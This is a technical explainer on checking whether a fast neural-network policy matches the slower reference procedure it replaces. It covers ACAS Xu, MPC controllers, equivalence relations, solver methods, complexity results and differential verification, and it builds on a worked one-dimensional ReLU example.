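# Equivalence checking between a fast learned policy and its slower reference procedure

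## A slow reference procedure and the fast policy that replaces it

Equivalence checking is the task of showing that two procedures give the same output on every input in an agreed range. Chip designers do it when they optimise a circuit, and compiler writers do it when they rearrange a program. In machine learning, the task is to check whether a fast policy gives the same outputs as the reference procedure it replaces. The reference procedure gives good answers but is slow, takes too much memory, or costs too much per answer. It might be a planner, an optimiser, a large precomputed table, or a language model reasoning at length. Developers train or generate the fast policy from the reference procedure's answers and run it instead, with the reference procedure now serving as the specification.

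### A table, a controller and an agent

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score five possible advisories (keep going, or turn left or right, gently or hard) for millions of encounters with another aircraft, and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the raw table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, and they estimated that it had to be under 120 MB to fit on older avionics hardware. They trained a neural network to output the scores, which takes up 2.4 MB.

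Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by solving an optimisation problem over a short future at every step, applying the first action, and solving again. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) trained a network to imitate such a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The controller took 20.73 milliseconds per decision on average and the network took 0.59, a speed-up of about 35 times. The reactor needs a decision only every half minute, so the controller was already fast enough, but the speed-up matters for faster machines and cheaper chips. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) describes one such machine, with the network running on the physical tool. Generating the reactor's training data still required running the slow controller on about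 6.4 million states, or about 37 hours of computation at the average time above.

The newest replacements are for language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and calls tools in a loop. Many agents have "skills", folders of written instructions for a recurring job, which the model reads and works through again for every request. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 14 model calls per request. The paper's system, SkillCache, records one completed run, and a second agent rewrites the record as small programs, leaving written steps where the job needs judgement. On 87 benchmark tasks, repeating a request this way used 81% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, and the paper describes the reward as "comparable". Reward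 here is an average score, so two procedures with the same reward can still fail on different tasks.

### What a claim of equivalence contains

An equivalence claim must specify the two procedures, a domain, and an equivalence relation. The domain is the set of inputs on which the procedures are supposed to agree. For the collision table, this could be just the grid points that the table stores, or it could also include every position between them, which would be a stronger claim. The equivalence relation defines what counts as agreement, such as identical outputs, outputs within some tolerance, or the same top-ranked advisory. A checker is the procedure that tests the claim. If the claim holds, the checker should produce a certificate, which is evidence that somebody else can check. If the claim fails, the checker should produce a counterexample, which is an input on which the two procedures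 violate the relation. A certificate covers only the two versions that were checked, so a retrained network needs a new one.

All this assumes that the reference procedure gives one definite answer per input. A table does, but agents often don't. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) ran several models three times on the same 42 tasks. The most consistent model gave conflicting answers on 38% of the tasks, and the least consistent did so on 74%. They conclude that nobody can prove a fast variant equivalent to such a reasoner, because the reasoner has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what it computes.

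High accuracy on a test set is a much weaker thing. The collision-avoidance network kept the table's turn advisories only 90–94% of the time, even with a training loss that Julian and colleagues designed to preserve them. In simulated encounters it still did better than the table on most of their safety and operational measures. So it may well be a good collision-avoidance system, but it is not the same one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, who work on simplified versions of these tables, require the right advisory at every grid state. They call this strictly stronger than an accuracy target, and point out that no finite test set can certify a complete input space. (The exception is a finite space that the test runs through entirely. Then the test is a proof.)

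Equivalence is also a stronger requirement than the usual proofs about neural networks establish, since they concern one property of one network. A typical property of the ACAS Xu networks is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and closing, which a network that always turned left would satisfy. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that researchers settled for single properties because functional correctness means that a program faithfully implements some mathematical function, and nobody can write down the function for recognising a cat. A reference procedure provides a function to check the learned policy against.

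The stronger claim is also limited because a faithful copy reproduces the reference procedure's mistakes. Neither kind of proof alone covers a whole flight. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions and found flights on which the networks failed to keep the aircraft apart, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

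### A running example

A one-dimensional system is small enough to check by hand. Its state is a number x in the domain [-3, 3]. A controller adds a push u in [-1, 1], so the next state is x' = x + u. The reference procedure is an MPC controller that looks one step ahead and picks the u that minimises (x + u)^2. This function is a parabola in u with its lowest point at u = -x, so the procedure returns -x clipped to [-1, 1].

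The fast policy is a ReLU network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU network alternates such units with affine steps, which multiply values by fixed weights, add them up and add a constant. Two units are enough here:

g(x) = 1 - ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x - 1)

An altered network has one weight changed from 1 to 0.9:

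h(x) = 1 - ReLU(x + 1) + 0.9 ReLU(x - 1)

The units switch on at x = -1 and x = 1, which cuts the domain into three parts. On each part both networks reduce to a linear formula.

| Part of the domain | Reference procedure | g(x) | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 ≤ x ≤ -1 | -x is at least 1, so 1 | 1 - 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| -1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | -x is within the limits, so -x | 1 - (x + 1) + 0 = -x | -x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | -x is at most -1, so -1 | 1 - (x + 1) + (x - 1) = -1 | -0.9 - 0.1x |

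The three parts cover the domain, and the columns for the reference procedure and g match on each part, so g equals the reference procedure exactly. The network h matches the reference procedure up to x = 1 and then differs from it by 0.1(x - 1). At x = 3 it returns -1.2 where the reference procedure returns -1, so x = 3 is a counterexample. The cost there is lower for h, at (3 - 1.2)^2 = 3.24 against 4 for the reference procedure, because h pushes harder than the limit allows.

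The proof holds for real numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, g(0.1) comes out as -0.10000000000000009 because the computer rounds the sum 0.1 + 1 before subtracting it. The outputs are therefore identical in the formula but not in the running code, which is one reason to allow a tolerance.

The exact match is less surprising given that the MPC law is always piecewise affine when the system and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, as Alsmeier and colleagues note. *YANNs* (2025) is about networks that represent piecewise-linear functions exactly. However, the number of pieces in the MPC law can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) automates the comparison in the table above for a pair of networks. It splits the domain until both networks are affine on each cell, compares their formulas, and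 returns a certificate or a counterexample.

### The tools

Interval bounds are the way to reason about many inputs at once that takes the least computation. One feeds the network a range instead of a number. For x in [-3, 3], x + 1 lies in [-2, 4], so the first unit of g outputs a value in [0, 4]. Similarly, x - 1 lies in [-4, 2], so the second unit outputs a value in [0, 2]. So g(x) lies between 1 - 4 + 0 = -3 and 1 - 0 + 2 = 3. These bounds are correct but wider than the true range, [-1, 1], because the calculation treats the two units as if each could have its own x.

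Abstract interpretation is the general method behind this. It runs a program on a simplified description of a whole set of inputs, built to include every value the program can reach. Intervals are the simplest such description. Zonotopes and polyhedra, which are many-sided shapes, give tighter bounds because they keep some of the relationships between values, but they take more computation.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and looks for values that make it true. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) encodes two networks as constraints and adds the constraint that their outputs differ. A ReLU with input z and output r becomes "either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z < 0 and r = 0". Any solution to the combined formula is a counterexample, and if there is none, the networks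 are equivalent. The encoding also covers clipping to [-1, 1], so it can express the reference procedure from the running example. Comparing that procedure with g gives no solution, while comparing it with h gives some x above 1. Most SMT solvers cannot handle functions that contain exponentials, such as the sigmoid.

A mixed-integer solver answers the same question by maximising the gap between the two outputs. The encoding gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and keeps everything else linear. The largest gap is 0 for g and 0.2 (at x = 3) for h.

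A sound checker never accepts a false claim, and a complete checker, given enough time, decides every claim of its kind. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. For example, g stays within [-1, 1], but an interval checker computes bounds of [-3, 3] and so cannot confirm this. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a violation reported because of such loose bounds a false alarm. The standard remedy, branch and bound, splits the problem according to whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, recomputes the bounds on each part, and repeats this until every part passes or it finds a real counterexample.

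SMT and mixed-integer solvers can be sound and complete for ReLU networks, but this makes them slow. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on-off patterns. The network g has two units and therefore four patterns, one of which cannot occur. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and therefore up to 2^300 patterns. Solvers avoid visiting most patterns, but Eleftheriadis and colleagues report that their method does not scale even to the usual networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

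The solver is itself a large program and may have bugs. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, deals with this by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. Any person or program, however unreliable, may propose a proof, and a small core called the kernel verifies every step against the rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be trusted to get the logic right, though someone still has to read the statement it proved. The three-case argument for g is short enough to write out in this way. For larger networks, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) takes a step toward this by writing a verifier's result as a chain of inference steps. One of its examples shows that a smaller abstract network covers every output of the full one, so if the smaller network has no counterexample, neither does the full one.

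### When the check happens

One can check agreement once, before the fast policy goes into use, as in the three-case proof. The result then holds for every input in the domain, but the policy and the reference procedure must both stay fixed, and the reference procedure must have a form that can be analysed mathematically. Alsmeier and colleagues aim for such a guarantee, based on how densely the training points cover the domain and how fast the outputs can change between them. In their reactor example, however, they estimated the controller's rate of change numerically.

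Alternatively, one can let the fast policy answer, check each output as it comes, and fall back on the reference procedure when the check fails. This helps only if checking an answer takes less computation than finding it. In the running example, the check needs no optimisation. A push u is right if u = -x and lies within the limits, or if u = 1 and x ≤ -1, or if u = -1 and x ≥ 1. At x = 3, h outputs -1.2, which fails all three conditions, so the reference procedure takes over. This method doesn't require analysing the network, which is a large advantage when the network is too big for a solver.

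The remaining option is to draw sample inputs, run the policy and the reference procedure on them, and count the disagreements. Statistical results such as Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, turn the count into a bound on how often the two disagree on inputs drawn the same way. Sampling is less useful when disagreements are rare, because the sample can miss them all. Ten points drawn uniformly at random from [-3, 3] have less than a 2% chance of all missing the region where h goes wrong. If h went wrong only above x = 2.99, a thousand points would have about a 19% chance of missing it.

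## What it means for the two to behave the same

In this section, r(x) is the reference procedure's output on input x, f(x) is the fast policy's output, and D is the domain. Two procedures can satisfy one equivalence relation and fail another, so you learn little from a certificate until you know which relation it covers.

### Equal and nearly equal outputs

Strict equality means that f(x) = r(x) for every x in D. The network g from the running example meets this condition, but strict equality is often unnecessary. Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that two classifiers that always rank the same class first may be interchangeable, even if they order the other classes differently.

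Epsilon-equivalence allows an error of fixed size:

||f(x) - r(x)|| ≤ ε for every x in D

Some papers write < instead of ≤, which matters only when the gap is exactly ε. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L∞ takes the largest absolute value. If a network gets all five collision-avoidance scores wrong by 0.1, the error is 0.5 in L1, about 0.22 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞, so an ε without a norm doesn't mean much. The smallest ε for which the altered network h is ε-equivalent to its reference procedure is 0.2.

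### The same choice

Many policies output one score per action, and the machine takes the action with the highest score. Top-1 equivalence compares only that action:

argmax_i f_i(x) = argmax_i r_i(x) for every x in D

Here argmax_i is the position of the largest score. Top-k equivalence, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues define it, requires the two rankings to have the same first k classes in the same order. The scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) both rank class 2 highest, followed by class 1 and then class 3, so they match for every k.

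A weaker relation requires agreement only where the reference network is confident. The softmax function, softmax_i(z) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), turns scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the network's confidence. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) define δ-top-1 equivalence as top-1 equivalence on the inputs where the reference network's confidence is at least δ, where δ is between 1/2 and 1. They study pruned networks, which have had parts removed to save computation. Pruning always changes some decisions, so full top-1 equivalence typically does not hold over a large region.

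This relation isn't symmetric. Suppose the reference network has confidences (0.6, 0.4) on every input and the fast policy has (0.05, 0.95). With δ = 0.9, the fast policy counts as equivalent because the reference network is never confident enough for the test to apply. If the roles are swapped, equivalence fails on every input. A certificate with a very high δ may therefore apply to almost no inputs. For three of the networks Teuber and colleagues tested, neither their tool nor the general-purpose verifier they compared it with could prove equivalence for any δ below 1 - 10^-7, which they call an extremely limited guarantee.

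### Permitted answers

A reference procedure may allow several outputs for an input x. Let R(x) be the set of these outputs. The fast policy refines the reference procedure if f(x) is in R(x) for every x in D. If the fast policy can also return several outputs for x, there must be at least one, and all of them must be in R(x). When R(x) has exactly one member for every x in D, refinement is the same as strict equality.

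Compiler writers need refinement because source programs can contain operations with no defined result. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a definition with three cases for the LLVM compiler framework. If the source program has undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, the optimised program may do anything. If the source returns "poison", a marker for an ill-defined value such as the result of an overflow, the optimised program may return any value but must not have undefined behaviour. If the source returns an ordinary value, the optimised program must return the same one.

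### Policies with state or randomness

Approximate bisimulation compares two systems that move from state to state. It pairs up their states so that paired states differ by at most ε, and whenever one system takes a step, the other can take a step that leads to another pair. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, apply the idea to networks without state, where it comes down to epsilon-equivalence. Their error is the largest value of ||f(x) - r(x)|| over the shared inputs. (One of their definitions describes it as the largest ε for which the relation holds. It has to be the smallest, since every larger ε also works, but the formula they compute is the right one.)

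A policy can be equivalent to the reference procedure within some tolerance even though their closed loops are not bisimilar with that precision. In the running example, starting from x = 3, the reference procedure moves the state through 2, 1 and 0, while h moves it through 1.8, 0.72 and 0. The push h chooses is always within 0.2 of the reference procedure's push in the same state, but after two steps the states are 0.28 apart. So h is 0.2-equivalent as a policy, but the closed loops are not bisimilar with precision 0.2.

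For a policy that chooses at random, the natural counterpart of strict equality is equality of output distributions, meaning that f(x) = a and r(x) = a have the same probability for every input x and every output a. The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For a finite set of outputs, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, if one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and the other with probabilities (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.1.

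A policy's return is the total reward it collects in a run. Equal expected return requires J(f) = J(r), where J is the return averaged over the starting states and any randomness. It does not require f and r to agree on any single decision.

### Which relation implies which

For deterministic policies in the same environment, strict equality implies all the other forms of equivalence. Top-k equivalence implies top-1, and top-1 implies δ-top-1 for every δ. The table gives a counterexample for each implication that fails. Where it lists scores, the reference procedure's scores come first.

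| What holds | What fails | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, ε = 0.02 in L∞ | Top-1 | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) |
| Top-1 | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.02 | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) |
| Top-1 | Top-2 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| δ-top-1, δ = 0.9 | Top-1 | Confidences (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) |
| Refinement | Same output as the reference procedure's own pick | It permits left and right and picks left; the fast policy picks right |
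| ε-equivalence of actions, ε = 0.001 | Nearly equal return | A push above 1 costs 100 points; the pushes are 1 and 1.001 |
| Equal return | Top-1 | Two routes of the same length, one to the left and one to the right |

Equal accuracy doesn't imply agreement. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 of the same 100 inputs can disagree on 20 of them, if one is wrong on inputs 1 to 10 and the other on inputs 11 to 20. They can't disagree on more than 20, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

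The failure in the table's first row happens only near a tie. Suppose the scores are ε-equivalent in L∞ and the reference procedure's top score leads every other by more than 2ε. The top score can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε, so the same action stays on top. This bound connects ε-equivalence to the confidence-based relation. If the reference network has confidence δ, the other actions share at most 1 - δ of the probability, so its top raw score leads each of the others by at least ln(δ/(1 - δ)). For δ = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2, which is more than 2ε when ε = 1, so raw scores that are ε-equivalent with ε = 1 give 0.9-top-1 equivalence.

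Even when the choice changes, the new action's reference score is at most 2ε below the best. If the fast policy chooses action a over action b, then f_a ≥ f_b, so r_a ≥ f_a - ε ≥ f_b - ε ≥ r_b - 2ε. The fast policy therefore refines a more lenient reference procedure that permits every action scoring within 2ε of the best. If the scores are accurate estimates of future reward, each such switch reduces that reward only slightly.

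Two random policies can have the same distribution over moves at every input and still differ in average return. In a two-step game that gives a reward of 1 if both moves are the same, a policy that flips a fresh coin at each step gets 0.5 on average. A policy that flips one coin and uses the result for both moves always gets 1, even though each of its moves, taken alone, is also fifty-fifty. Matching the distribution at each input does guarantee the same average return if every step uses fresh randomness and the input contains everything the policy remembers.

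### Hard cases

When two actions tie for the top score, "the highest-scoring action" is ambiguous. Eleftheriadis and colleagues take the one with the lowest index. Teuber and colleagues instead require every action with the top score in the reference network to have the top score, possibly tied, in the other network. These rules can lead to opposite results. With reference scores (0.4, 0.6) and fast scores (0.5, 0.5), the lowest-index rule is violated because it picks action 2 for the reference and action 1 for the fast policy, while the rule of Teuber and colleagues is satisfied. With reference scores (0.5, 0.5) and fast scores (0.6, 0.4), the lowest-index rule is satisfied because it picks action 1 for both, but the rule of Teuber and colleagues is violated because action 2 has the top score only in the reference. A claim of top-1 equivalence therefore has to include the tie-breaking rule,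 which should be the one used by the software that picks the action.

**Several equally good answers.** Suppose the reference procedure picks a push u that minimises (u^2 - 1)^2. Both -1 and 1 reach the minimum of 0, much as a car can pass a tree on either side. If the training data contain both answers equally often, a network that minimises squared error will learn their average, u = 0, where the objective is 1. Strict equality with the answer the reference procedure returned would reject a policy that always picks the other one. Epsilon-equivalence with ε = 1 would accept the average. Refinement with R(x) = {-1, 1} accepts either answer and rejects the average.

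A random reference procedure can fail a test of strict equality even against itself. If it picks one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, two independent runs agree only 58% of the time (0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58). Treating the random seed as part of the input makes the procedure deterministic, but requires the fast policy to use the seed in the same way. Another option is to compare the action distributions of the policy and the reference. Refinement is risky here because always playing rock refines a strategy that plays rock, paper and scissors at random, but loses to any opponent who notices.

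If a planner times out after ten seconds on some inputs, r(x) is undefined for them. One can remove those inputs from D, count "no answer" as an output that the fast policy has to reproduce, or permit any output, as compiler writers do for programs with undefined behavior. Permitting any output is dangerous for a vehicle, because a policy that drives into a wall would still satisfy the specification, so it would be better to specify a set of permitted outputs, such as braking. A time limit in seconds also makes the specification depend on the hardware, because a faster computer times out on fewer inputs. Limiting the number of planning steps instead avoids this.

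**Floating point.** *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) defines two implementations of a model as equivalent if they realise the same function. Whether they do can depend on whether the function is defined over real numbers or floating-point numbers. Rounding already makes g differ from its reference procedure, and it can make two implementations of a single formula differ. In double precision, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6000000000000001 or to 0.6, depending on which two the computer adds first. For epsilon-equivalence, a larger tolerance accounts for rounding. If rounding changes the two outputs by at most e_r and e_f, a proof for real numbers with tolerance ε gives a proof for the running code with tolerance ε + e_r + e_f. No similar adjustment works for strict equality, and one works for top-1 equivalence only away from ties.

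The checker can also have rounding problems. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) found that their solver returned drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on the queries it had run before. They now use an exact solver, which works with fractions, to confirm that a case is impossible before they discard it.

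### How hard it is to decide

A problem is in NP if every "yes" comes with short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The question "do these two ReLU networks disagree somewhere?" is in NP. The evidence is a list of which units are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, both networks are linear and a standard solver quickly finds the counterexample. (The 2021 proof by Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence. The 2024 paper points out a flaw in that step and repairs it with the on-off list.)

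Finding a violation of epsilon-equivalence or top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, so proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete. As *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes, a coNP-complete problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proofs express logic as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not q" becomes 1 - q, "q1 or q2 or q3" becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - q1 - q2 - q3), and the sum of n such clauses reaches n only if all of them are true. A ReLU network can therefore encode a logical puzzle, with some extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. It follows that the basic verification question, whether some input to a given network meets a given set of linear constraints on its input and output, is NP-complete.

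For epsilon-equivalence, the 2021 paper turns this question into a comparison of two networks. One is N. The other is N with a bump added to its output. For each constraint, let v be the amount by which an input breaks it, with v negative if there is room to spare. Extra units compute d, the largest value of max(0, v + ε) over all constraints, and the bump is max(0, 2ε - d). If the input meets every constraint, d is at most ε and the bump is at least ε. If the input breaks one, d is above ε and the bump is below ε. The networks therefore differ by ε or more exactly on the inputs that solve the original problem. (The paper requires a difference strictly below ε, so these are violations.)

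The 2024 paper does the same for top-1 equivalence. One network always prefers class 1. The other outputs (d, -d), where d is now the largest v over all constraints. It prefers class 2 only when d is negative, which happens exactly when the input strictly satisfies every constraint. The δ-top-1 relation is at least as hard, but the paper doesn't show that it is in coNP, because the argument with the on-off list doesn't work with the exponentials in softmax.

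Strict equality over all real inputs can be checked in polynomial time if f and r each have one hidden layer. Their difference f - r is then also a network with one hidden layer, and it is zero everywhere only if it has a single linear piece and that piece is zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that one can test in polynomial time whether such a network has more than one piece. With a second hidden layer, checking equality becomes hard. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs a positive number is NP-hard, and applying a ReLU to its output gives a network with two hidden layers that is zero everywhere exactly when the original network never outputs a positive number. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this to derive the coNP-hardness of strict equality.

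The number of inputs matters a great deal. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider the naive method of listing every linear piece. For a network with ℓ - 1 hidden layers of at most n units each and d inputs, this takes time proportional to about n^((ℓ-1)d), which is polynomial in n if depth and input dimension are fixed. They also prove that no method does essentially better in the worst case, assuming that certain logic problems need exponential time. Polynomial time can still be impractical. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51.

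No algorithm, however slow, can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. For any program P, let A(n) run P for n steps and return 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise, and let B(n) always return 0. A and B are equivalent exactly if P never stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every P.

The same limit can apply to sequence models. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language used as a mathematical model of transformers, the networks behind language models. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program rejects every input, by building programs that accept some input only if a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) uses such equations to prove a similar result for a class of transformers with only two layers.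 An equivalence checker could decide whether a program rejects every input by comparing it with one that does, so no such checker can exist either. These results require inputs of unlimited length. With a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, so equivalence is decidable in principle, though trying every input is usually impractical.

The results rule out a checker that is sound, complete and fast on every pair of networks, but not one that is fast on the pairs people care about, or one that sometimes answers "don't know". The 2021 tool proved epsilon-equivalence with ε = 0.05 for four retrained or smaller copies of ACAS Xu networks, on selected parts of the input space, in 85 to 327 seconds. An earlier mixed-integer tool hit the three-hour limit on three of the four. A counterexample to equivalence is always short and easy to check, but unless NP = coNP, some true claims of equivalence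 have no short certificate.

### The reference procedure as the specification

The case for checking against the reference procedure has five premises:

1. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for this task by hand.
2. The reference procedure assigns an output, or a set of permitted outputs, to every input in the domain.
3. There are good grounds for accepting what the reference procedure does on the domain.
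4. Those grounds carry over to any policy that stands in the chosen relation to the reference procedure.
5. The fast policy stands in that relation, and in use it will only meet inputs from the domain.

If all five premises hold, there are good grounds for accepting the fast policy. Teuber and colleagues (2024) support the first premise, calling network specification at most a partially solved problem. Most of the hard cases above are failures of the second premise. A certificate establishes the first half of the fifth.

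The fourth premise depends on the relation. In the running example, the reference procedure always keeps the push within [-1, 1], but h is 0.2-equivalent to it and pushes with -1.2. A property of the outputs carries over only if the reference procedure has it with a margin of at least ε. If the reference procedure kept the push within [-0.8, 0.8], every 0.2-equivalent policy would keep it within [-1, 1]. The reasoning also works from the small network to the large one, and Xiang and Shao use compressed networks to verify the original ACAS Xu networks faster.

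The third premise is the one that critics attack. Teuber and colleagues assume it; they say that they consider the reference network trustworthy, including its confidence. Now suppose that the track in the running example has a pothole between 0.9 and 1.1. From x = 3, the reference procedure goes to 2 and then to 1, which is in the pothole. The network g, which is certified as strictly equal to the reference, does the same. The network h, which fails the equivalence check, goes from 1.8 to 0.72 and misses the pothole, but only by luck, since from x = 2.1 it lands in it at 0.99. An equivalence check would not have revealed the problem, and it would also reject a policy that differed from the reference only by steering around the pothole.

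An alternative to equivalence checking is to prove safety properties of the fast policy directly. For example, a checker would refute the property "the next state is never in the pothole" for g at x = 2. This approach doesn't require trusting the reference procedure, and it allows the fast policy to be better than the reference. In the worst case it is no easier than equivalence checking, because verifying a property of a single ReLU network is also coNP-complete, but there is only one network to analyse.

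The weakness of checking properties is that somebody has to write them. A policy that never pushes respects the limit on u and stays out of the pothole if it starts outside, but it makes no progress. One can add a property that requires progress, and another when the next useless policy is found, but nobody can tell when the list is complete. The reference procedure is useful for the requirements that nobody thought to write down. The evidence for it may consist of simulations, test flights or years of service, none of which can be translated into a short list of formulas.

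The objection is right that equivalence can't make a bad reference procedure good, but that doesn't mean property checks can replace equivalence checking. Where engineers can state a hazard precisely, they should prove its absence for the fast policy directly, because a proof through the reference procedure depends on the third premise and on having enough margin. They should use equivalence checking for the rest of the behaviour. If a property check finds a fault that the policy and the reference procedure share, developers should fix it in the reference procedure and can then retrain the fast policy from the corrected version.

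## Proving that two networks agree over a whole region

Sometimes the reference procedure is itself a neural network, usually because developers validated a large network and then compressed it by pruning it, retraining it or storing its weights with fewer digits. Engineers can also write some other procedures exactly as networks, as with g in the running example. In this section, g stands in for the reference procedure and h is the fast policy. The task is to bound g(x) - h(x) for every x in [-3, 3] at once.

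### Joining the two networks

The direct method combines both networks into one larger network, often called a product network, which gives them the same input x and outputs r(x) - f(x). A solver then searches for an input where this output is greater than ε or less than -ε.

For a mixed-integer solver, each ReLU becomes a few inequalities. Take the second unit of g, whose input z = x - 1 lies in [-4, 2]. Its output p has to satisfy

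p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ 2a, p ≤ z + 4(1 - a), where a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the inequalities force p = z, and if a = 0, they force p = 0. The numbers 2 and 4 come from the interval bounds on z, so a solver needs some bounds before it can start. The network h has its own copies of both units, which makes four switches and 16 on-off patterns. Only three patterns can occur (apart from the points where a unit switches), because both networks receive the same x, but the solver has to deduce this. A pair of ACAS Xu networks has 600 switches.

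An advantage of the product network is that a verifier for single networks can check it. Such verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Until recently, their common input format could describe only one network per query, although many verification tasks involve several (*VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026). The new version of the format allows several networks per query. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competing tools could already handle most of the problems written in it.

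One of the competition's older problem sets compares a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear formulas, each of which should match the network within a margin on its own part of the input space. The old format could not compare an output with a formula in the inputs, so its designers worked around this by adding a connection that carries the inputs through to the output layer, and one more linear layer that computes the formula there.

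### Why separate bounds are too loose

Solvers compute bounds to avoid checking most on-off patterns, and tighter bounds let them skip more. Interval bounds on each network alone give g in [-3, 3], as before. For h, the second unit contributes at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so h lies in [1 - 4, 1 + 1.8] = [-3, 2.8]. From these two ranges alone, g - h could be as low as -3 - 2.8 = -5.8 and as high as 3 + 3 = 6.

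Subtracting the formulas first gives a very different answer. The terms 1 and ReLU(x + 1) appear in both networks and cancel, which leaves

g(x) - h(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x - 1).

Since ReLU(x - 1) lies in [0, 2], the difference lies in [0, 0.2], which is its exact range. Computing a separate interval for each network loses this precision because it allows the two networks to receive different values of x.

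Requiring both networks to share x helps, but not enough. Suppose a solver keeps x shared and relaxes the switches, so that a may be any number between 0 and 1. The inequalities above then allow any p between ReLU(z) and (z + 4)/3. With the same relaxation for the first units, at x = 0 the unit in g can output 1 while the identical unit in h outputs 2, because the relaxed problem has no constraint that forces identical units with identical inputs to give identical outputs.

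The table shows the bounds on g - h that five methods give without splitting the domain. The next part explains the two methods that track the difference.

| Method | Bounds on g(x) - h(x) |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [-5.8, 6] |
| Separate zonotopes, then subtracted | [-2.67, 2.73] |
| Product network with relaxed switches | [-1.93, 2] |
| Differential zonotope | [-0.13, 0.2] |
| Differential intervals | [0, 0.2] |

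Splitting the domain can tighten loose bounds, but it adds computation. Proving 0.25-equivalence from separate intervals requires cutting [-3, 3] into about 40 pieces, the narrowest less than 0.03 wide. This is manageable in one dimension, but with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, 40 pieces per input would make about 100 million boxes. The methods that track the difference prove 0.25-equivalence on [-3, 3] without splitting it.

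### Tracking the difference

Differential verification bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Paulsen and two colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *ReluDiff* (2020). Their test case compares a network g with itself. Bounding the two copies separately gives a difference in [-6, 6], whereas tracking the difference directly gives zero at every layer.

Let x and y now be the values that a layer of the reference network and the matching layer of the fast policy receive, and let Δ = x - y. The affine step multiplies x by weights W_r and adds b_r, and does the same to y with W_f and b_f. The new difference is

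W_r x + b_r - (W_f y + b_f) = W_r Δ + (W_r - W_f) y + (b_r - b_f).

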